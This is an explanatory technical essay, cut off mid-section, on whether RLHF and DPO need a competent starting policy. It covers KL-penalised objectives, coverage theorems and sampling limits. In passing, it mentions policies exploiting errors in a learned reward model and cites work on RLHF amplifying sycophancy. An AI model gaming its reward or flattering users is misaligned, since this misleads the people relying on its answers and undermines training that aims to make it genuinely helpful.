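# Why preference learning needs a competent starting policy

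## How preference learning works and what it starts from

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which answers are better. An annotator, or increasingly another AI model, picks one of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Developers of AI assistants still rely on it for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and general helpfulness.

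Developers almost never apply preference learning to an untrained network. Before collecting preferences, they train the model on a vast amount of text and on answering questions, so it can already produce good answers. Many researchers infer that preference learning only makes those answers more frequent. Evaluating that inference requires some familiarity with the procedure, because the starting model is used in more than one part of it.

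### A language model as a policy

Reinforcement learning uses trial, error and reward to train a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in every situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes how this applies to a language model. The situation is the prompt together with the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers prompt $x$ with the whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

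The starting policy matters far more for language models than for textbook reinforcement learning problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random, but with only two actions the room still reaches the right temperature now and then, which is enough to learn from. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000. A network with random weights that wrote fifty tokens would be drawing from roughly $10^{235}$ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish, and an annotator comparing two of them would have no basis for preferring either. RLHF begins from a pretrained model rather than from the random weights usually used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

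### The training pipeline

Lambert illustrates differences of style with a prompt that can also illustrate the whole pipeline: "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking."

In pretraining, developers adjust the network so that it gives high probability to each next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It might carry on the panicking speaker's message or add an invented forum thread underneath. Lambert gives a real example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on it, both named George W. Bush. The base model then ran on into executive orders, a gambling statute and calendar trivia, while the assistant gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

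Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers train the base model to imitate example responses, using the same next-token objective as before but applying it only to the response tokens. OpenAI's researchers set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how they turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Lambert says SFT in that era used about 10,000 examples, compared with about a million for Tülu 3. After SFT, the model replies to the panicking speaker. Some of its replies are blunt (practise the slides, sleep, stop overthinking it) and some are warm (that sounds stressful, do one run-through, then rest). Lambert considers this stage a precondition because most of the later steps "cannot be performed" without basic instruction-following.

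The developers then sample two replies to the same prompt and ask an annotator to choose. If the annotator picks the warm one, the two replies become a preference pair, with the warm one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting comparisons is practical because people find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer from scratch.

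Thousands of such pairs train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x, y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, with zero giving one half. If the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the model predicts that annotators will choose the warm reply about 82 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes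 nothing. The reward model can therefore rank the warm reply above the blunt one, but no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes acceptable.

In the last stage the policy writes fresh replies to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the network's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The formal goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

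The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ sampled from the policy $\pi$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

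In practice, developers subtract the penalty for moving away from the reference policy from the reward of each sampled response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response whose probability has risen from 1 per cent to 10 per cent loses 0.23 points. One that has risen to 10 per cent from one in a million loses 1.15 points, because it was much rarer at the start. The policy that maximises the objective is the reference policy with each response's probability rescaled according to its reward.

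In the standard procedure, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes it, the SFT model writes the responses that annotators compare, often supplies the reward model's initial weights, and serves as both the reference policy and the starting policy for reinforcement learning. If the SFT model were weak, annotators would have poor responses to compare, the KL penalty would keep the trained policy close to poor behaviour, and reinforcement learning would start from a poor policy.

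Current practice is more complicated than this sequence. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely go through the steps only once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Developers of several recent open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, train specialist models and then distil them into one. SFT remains in use despite these changes, and the November 2026 version of Lambert's book still describes it as part of training every modern model that uses RLHF.

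### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no fresh samples, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

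The symbols mean the same as before, and the average is now over the pairs in the dataset. The first fraction compares the probability of the chosen response with its probability under the reference policy, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Each logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as a reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted odds for every pair are even. Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

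The DPO loss doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely in absolute terms. Lambert notes that the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further, so DPO can rank the warm reply correctly while making the model less likely to write it. DPO also still starts from a prepared model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model to use as the reference, they made a substitute by first training on the chosen responses alone.

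### Some terms for data and rewards

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data are responses from any other source. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference pairs with a question about who is president of South Africa, which Flan-T5-XXL answered with "Jacob Zuma" and GPT-4 with Cyril Ramaphosa. That pair is off-policy when used to train any third model.

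A sparse reward gives credit only for complete success, as when a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, for instance in proportion to the number of tests passed.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@100 of about 63 per cent.

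### Three forms of the claim

The claim that preference learning needs a competent starting policy has several versions, some stronger than others, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

The weak form of the claim is that a poor starting policy makes learning slow. This is hard to dispute, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs a hundred times as many samples per success as one that succeeds once in ten.

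The middle form of the claim is that a poor start makes learning infeasible at realistic budgets. This kind of reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so if they all earn the same score, the model has no better response to shift towards. Lambert describes developers who sample around sixteen answers per problem before training and keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. In a run of 1,000 prompts with sixteen samples each, a success rate of 1 per cent yields about 160 successes. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number is 0.016, so the run will almost certainly produce none. On this reading, a starting policy is competent if acceptable responses are probable enough to appear among the samples drawn within the training budget. Researchers call this probability "coverage". Competence therefore depends on the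 budget as well as the model.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes the strong form of the claim, that feedback never adds anything new. It states that RLHF "does not fundamentally extend a base model's capabilities" because the trained policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy. A correct line of reasoning with zero probability under the reference therefore keeps zero probability, however good the reward model is. The algebra is sound when the probability is exactly zero, but how often that happens in a real model is a separate question.

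Practical guides tend to move from the middle form to the strong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a model that solves 10 per cent of maths problems after SFT might reach 80 per cent through reinforcement learning, while a model that solves none will make no progress. It also lists wholly absent capabilities among the things that reinforcement learning cannot introduce. But a measured success rate of zero is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent fails sixteen times in a row 44 per cent of the time. Claims about novelty therefore need to state the number of samples. Sharpening means making already sampled successes more frequent, and expansion means succeeding where the starting policy does not within that number of samples.

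Lambert describes post-training, which is all training after pretraining, as drawing out potential that the base model already has, but he now expects that description to hold only for light training. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 per cent of the time used to pretrain its base model. Developers have since used much more compute for this stage.

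### Evidence from verifiable rewards

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces preference judgements with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the problem is to sum the primes below 20. A short program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of tests.

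Training still samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both RLHF with a KL penalty and best-of-N selection (sampling several answers and keeping the top scorer) as reweighting the base policy's samples towards higher reward. This description applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check. If training stalls because no sample succeeds, the cause is the reliance on the base policy's samples, which both kinds of reward share. Verifiable tasks also let researchers count successes, and so compute pass@k before and after training, with more confidence than they could for advice to a panicking speaker.

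The comparison is imperfect, and its flaws do not all favor the same conclusion. A preference reward comes from a learned model, which is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit, whereas a program that runs tests cannot be flattered, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. Rafailov and colleagues give the reward model's limits as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty because their automated checks are harder to exploit. Their models can then move further from the starting policy than ordinary RLHF would allow, so expansion in such a run does not show that preference learning with the penalty would achieve the same.

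Preference rewards are also noisy, because annotators differ in attention, expertise and values. According to Liu and colleagues, the main statistical difficulty in RLHF is estimating a reward from such judgements, while with verifiable rewards it is exploring a huge space of responses where positive signals are rare.

The most important difference for the claim is that preference rewards are graded. A reward model gives two mediocre replies different scores, whereas a checker gives two wrong answers the same zero, so preference training can still move a policy that has never written a good reply towards the less bad one. Failures with all-or-nothing checks may therefore overstate how competent the starting policy must be for preference learning. But the training signal is only as good as the reward model's ranking, which in the standard pipeline is learned from pairs of replies written by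 the SFT model. If none of those pairs contained a good reply, the reward model's scores for good replies are extrapolations.

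## What the training objective permits

The strong form of the claim, that feedback only reweights what the reference policy already produces, comes from an exact formula for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. This formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. A real run may not get there, and a weak starting policy causes different problems in a real run than it does in the ideal case.

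### The optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula in a few steps. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

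The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, so the choice of $\pi$ does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

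The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference therefore stays at zero, whatever its finite reward. The penalty also rules out such a response, because a policy that gave it any probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference.

The formula also implies that training multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, so two responses with equal reward keep their original odds. If the usual wording of a warm reply was a thousand times more likely than an unusual wording with the same reward, it still is after training. *SAGE* (2026) criticises the KL penalty because a correct but rare line of reasoning gains only in proportion to its initial probability.

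### The price of a rare response

Suppose that good responses to a prompt have a combined probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and that each scores one point more than any bad response. The combined probability matters here because any particular wording is rare. A specific fifty-token reply has a probability of about one in a million even if the model gives each token 76 per cent.

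Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the optimum for rewards with only two values. If $p$ is the starting probability of success, the optimal policy succeeds with probability

$$\mu = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000 and the good responses end up with 2.2 per cent. With $\beta$ at 0.05 it is about 485 million and they end up with 99.8 per cent. The same formula gives the results for other starting points:

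| $\beta$ | Multiplier | Starting at 1 in 100 | Starting at 1 in a million | Starting at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 7 in a million | 7 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 33% |

These are realistic settings. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The jump between 0.1 and 0.05 occurs because the penalty for complete success falls below the reward for it. Dymetman shows that complete success requires a KL divergence of $-\log p$, which is 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, more than the single point of reward available. At 0.05, it is only 0.69. A response ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the divergence. The penalty therefore discourages rare responses but sets no absolute limit on how rare they can be, and it grows slowly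 as they get rarer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar result for a penalty that uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. As long as the reference gives every option some probability, a finite ratio of reward gap to $\beta$ is enough to put nearly all the probability on the best one.

Reward and $\beta$ affect the optimal policy only through their ratio, so doubling the reward advantage has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better response 73 per cent of the time when its reward advantage is one point, and 88 per cent of the time when it is two. If the starting policy produces the better response one time in a million and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 2.2 per cent of the time with a one-point advantage and 99.8 per cent of the time with a two-point advantage.

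If rewards are graded, good responses also have to compete with mediocre ones. If the example includes a mediocre reply that starts at 1 per cent probability and earns half a point, that reply makes up 59 per cent of the optimal policy at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the good responses fall from 2.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the good responses make up 69 per cent.

Dymetman uses the formula to warn that starting models compared at a fixed $\beta$ have different target success rates under the objective. To reach 90 per cent success, a model that starts at 10 per cent needs a $\beta$ of 0.23, while one that starts at 50 per cent can do so with 0.45, a penalty about twice as strong.

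### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. When $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is the original model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. Sampling from the original model and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive would give the same distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence for any $\beta$.

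This is mathematically correct, and it explains both results above, since a prior of zero stays at zero and strong enough evidence overcomes any other prior. A posterior can be very far from its prior, so training can do more than bring out what the model was already inclined to do. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.05, the trained policy nearly always writes something that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts.

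The reward term is also only loosely "evidence". A one-point advantage corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that an annotator prefers the response. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the update multiplies the response's odds by 2.7 to the tenth power, as though ten independent annotators had each supplied that much evidence. The tenth power comes from the developers' choice of $\beta$, not from ten collected judgements. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading and treats the strength of the penalty as expressing how far to trust the reward. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping the run once the policy has moved a set distance. If so, the exact posterior may matter less than when the developers stop.

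Korbak and colleagues concede that a network may be unable to represent the posterior, in which case training can only approximate it, and that their account does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The most useful part of their argument for judging what a starting policy has to supply is the distinction between defining a target distribution and getting a model to match it. An objective's optimum can put 99.8 per cent of its probability on good responses even if the training algorithm never comes near that optimum.

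### Removing the penalty or moving the reference

Without the penalty, the objective no longer discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues argue that removing the penalty does more harm than good, because the policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. They credit the penalty, more than the reward maximisation, with the success of RLHF. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty and still trained capable models. Their results contradict the argument in practice but not the mathematics, since a finite training run need not reach the optimum.

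With right-or-wrong rewards, removing the KL penalty leaves the optimum undetermined. Dymetman notes that every policy that always answers correctly gets the maximum reward, whether it repeats one answer or keeps the full variety of the reference. If $\beta$ shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on correctness, which keeps that variety. Real networks often can't represent this distribution, and Dymetman argues that they collapse onto a few correct answers instead. In a toy model with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, optimising at a $\beta$ of 0.1 put 97 per cent of the probability on one sequence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and says the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

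Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Each replacement applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so two full rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.05$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that updating the reference at every iteration resembles training with no penalty.

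The starting policy keeps some of its influence even then. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours those closest in KL divergence to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proposes a mechanism: each update keeps the new policy close to the current one. Many small updates might still add up to a large change over a long run, but they need rewarded responses to give them a direction.

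### The sampling obstacle

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by following the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the average reward fastest. With $\theta$ standing for the weights,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average on the right is over the policy's own responses, and developers estimate it from a batch of samples. A response missing from the batch contributes nothing to the estimate, however high its reward would have been. If good responses have a probability of one in a million, it takes a million samples on average to get the first one, and one run in twenty would still have none after three million.

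As successful responses become rarer, the difficulty of sampling one grows much faster than the KL penalty for producing them reliably. If the starting policy's success rate is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the KL divergence needed for complete success doubles, but the expected number of samples before the first success is a thousand times larger. Training will therefore usually fail to find very rare responses, even at values of $\beta$ where the objective would favour them.

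Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, produced the effect deliberately by rewarding several models for writing an exact film quotation, with no partial credit. Qwen2-7B wrote it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48 per cent to only 10 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, never wrote it in 10,000 samples, either before or after training. But when the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the quotation 43 per cent of the time, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 100 per cent. The model was capable of the behaviour, but without fine-tuning it had produced no successes to reinforce.

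Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 per cent. Partial credit helps because it can divide a rare success into more common steps. Suppose a good response requires five unusual choices, each with a probability of one in sixteen, so that all five occur together about once in a million samples. If the reward credits each choice separately, the first takes about sixteen samples to appear, and training can make it common before the others matter. The starting policy then has to be competent only at the next step, provided that the partial rewards lead towards the good response and not to a dead end that resembles it.

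A language model almost never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. The network gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite response the generation rules allow therefore has some probability. Zeros arise mainly when developers restrict sampling, for instance by discarding all but the most likely tokens at each step.

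The strict zero in the formula is thus a poor guide to what training can reach. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question correctly has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing even one correct answer in 8,192 attempts (pass@8,192). Wu and colleagues replace the zero with a threshold, counting a question as accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds a stated level. On this definition, training can make a question accessible without adding any response that the model was strictly unable to write before.

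### When all the samples earn the same reward

More samples do not always solve the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the policy gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the model's responses to it earn nearly equal rewards:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the average reward, $L$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's scores are to its weights. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses. When almost all the probability lies on responses with the same reward, training has almost no better responses to shift probability towards, even if the average reward is very low. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the chance of success is one in a million, the standard deviation is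 0.001.

The theorem concerns the exact gradient, before any error from sampling. To rule out sampling error in experiments, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers with few enough labels to compute the gradient directly. They first taught a network several randomly chosen labels for each input, then rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was one the network had not learned. On those inputs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with the exact gradient, while supervised training on the same labels succeeded quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, compared with $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$ for supervised training. With a standard deviation of 0.001, $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ is a million and $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$ is about seven.

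The same pattern appeared with text. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of prose, reinforcement learning alone brought the T5-base model to an average training reward of 0.10. Neither raising the learning rate nor trying to make the samples more varied helped. Starting with a round of SFT brought the final reward to 0.54. When SFT used only 1 per cent of the labelled inputs and 40 per cent of the usual training steps, the later reinforcement learning still reached 96 per cent of the reward that followed full SFT. This suggests that SFT has to get the model writing responses that earn different rewards, but need not teach it the whole task. However, the models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

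Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the work to reward models and to language models of up to eight billion parameters. Researchers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be arbitrarily slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy tends to produce. They also proved that a reward model that works well for one starting policy can fail for another, because the policies produce different responses.

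This weakens the advantage that graded preference rewards have over all-or-nothing checks. If every reply a model is likely to give the panicking speaker scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the differences provide very little training signal, even if the reward model would score a helpful reply much higher.

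## Theorems on how much feedback is needed

A starting policy is competent if it produces acceptable responses within the training budget, but this definition doesn't specify how large that budget must be. Several groups have proved theorems relating the required budget to the policy's coverage. The theorems differ on what the policy has to cover and on whether poor coverage increases the amount of feedback needed, the amount of computation, or both.

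Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a policy's coverage by

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. For a single prompt, this is the expected number of samples needed to get one of those responses, so lower values mean better coverage. Hard prompts dominate the average. A policy that finds a best response half the time on one prompt and once in 1,000 attempts on another has a $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ of 501, even though its average success rate is 25 per cent.

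This number limits how often best-of-N sampling fails. With $N$ samples per prompt, the chance that none of them is a best response is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi / N$. It is harder to determine whether a training algorithm can do as well with a similar number of samples.

### Coverage and pretraining loss

Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that coverage is a better guide to what the model can do after further training. They define a coverage profile:

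$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy that succeeds at the task and $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model. The profile $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of $\pi$'s responses that $\pi$ writes at least $N$ times as often as $\hat\pi$ does. Chen and colleagues prove that a small $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. When the number of samples is proportional to $N$, the shortfall is about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

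Cross-entropy gives some information about coverage. It differs from the KL divergence between the text and the model only by a constant, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most that divergence divided by $\log(N/e)$. By this bound, keeping the shortfall to $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples. A divergence of 1 and a target shortfall of 10 per cent require about 22,000 samples. But the divergence adds up over tokens, so a response twice as long might have a divergence of 2, which raises the estimate to 485 million.

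That estimate is often far too pessimistic. Suppose a model learns from 500 examples, drawn from a distribution in which a particular response has a probability of one in 1,000. There is a 61 per cent chance that the response appears in none of the examples. A model that fits the examples exactly then gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The loss of coverage is only 0.001, because the missing response accounts for one in 1,000 draws.

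Chen and colleagues' main theorem generalises this example. For a linear model with $d$ adjustable weights trained on $n$ examples, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ shrinks roughly as $d/n$ and depends only logarithmically on the length of the response, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. They also found that in small models trained on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better predictor of pass@N.

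The theorem assumes that the pretraining text already contains good responses to the task and that the model class can represent the distribution of that text exactly. The proof of necessity applies only to best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments, which suggest that a model's best-of-N performance predicts how well it will do after training.

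### What the preference pairs have to cover

DPO raises a separate problem because it learns only from the responses in its dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF when both use the same preference pairs, with responses generated by the reference policy. The paper assumes that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true rewards are bounded.

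Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

One possible policy always writes the same string, whatever that string is, so the reference has to give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, including the bad ones. Local coverage sets a similar limit, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If $\varepsilon_r$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, then

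$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\big)$$

where $J$ is the KL-penalised objective and $O$ hides constant factors.

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show why DPO needs the stronger condition. The reference policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$, so the data contain no information about $y_3$. Suppose DPO learns rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ that are each 0.01 points too low. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 10 per cent or so goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence is then infinite, and the policy's value under the objective is minus infinity, even though the policy fits the data almost perfectly.

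RLHF would penalize this error because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which would include $y_3$ if the policy started writing it. This protection requires bounded reward model scores, because an unbounded score for $y_3$ could outweigh any penalty.

The bounds are too loose for developers to use in deciding how many pairs to collect. There are about $10^{235}$ strings of fifty tokens, so the reference must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-235}$ or less, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{235}$. Even $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ can be very large, because a policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference can still make a few responses far more likely than the reference does. The counterexample shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training will find it.

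Real networks generalise between responses, which can help DPO. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a linear model represents $y_2$ as halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$. If annotators prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, the model scores $y_3$ higher still. Training then makes $y_3$ more likely and both compared responses less likely, although $y_3$ never appeared in the data. A fall in both probabilities can make a DPO-trained model write fewer good replies, but in this example it reflects correct extrapolation.

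Song and colleagues tested the role of the penalty by adding a KL term computed on fresh samples to DPO, without collecting new preferences. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries 50.5 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for DPO's, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. This supports their explanation for at least part of the advantage that online training often has over offline training.

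Fresh preferences can help more than a fresh penalty. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the error of offline methods shrinks only as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures the initial coverage and $n$ is the number of preferences, so halving the error takes four times as many preferences. On-policy DPO can use a first batch of about $C$ preferences to reach a policy with better coverage, then sample the next batch from that policy. Poor initial coverage still means that the first batch must be large, but its effect does not persist through every later batch.

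### Feedback and computation

Human judgements cost far more than samples from a model, so developers would much rather make up for poor coverage with more samples than with more judgements. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) therefore distinguish the number of responses for which an algorithm requests a reward, $T_{\mathrm{data}}$, from the number it samples, $T_{\mathrm{comp}}$. Their measure of coverage, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ to its probability under the reference.

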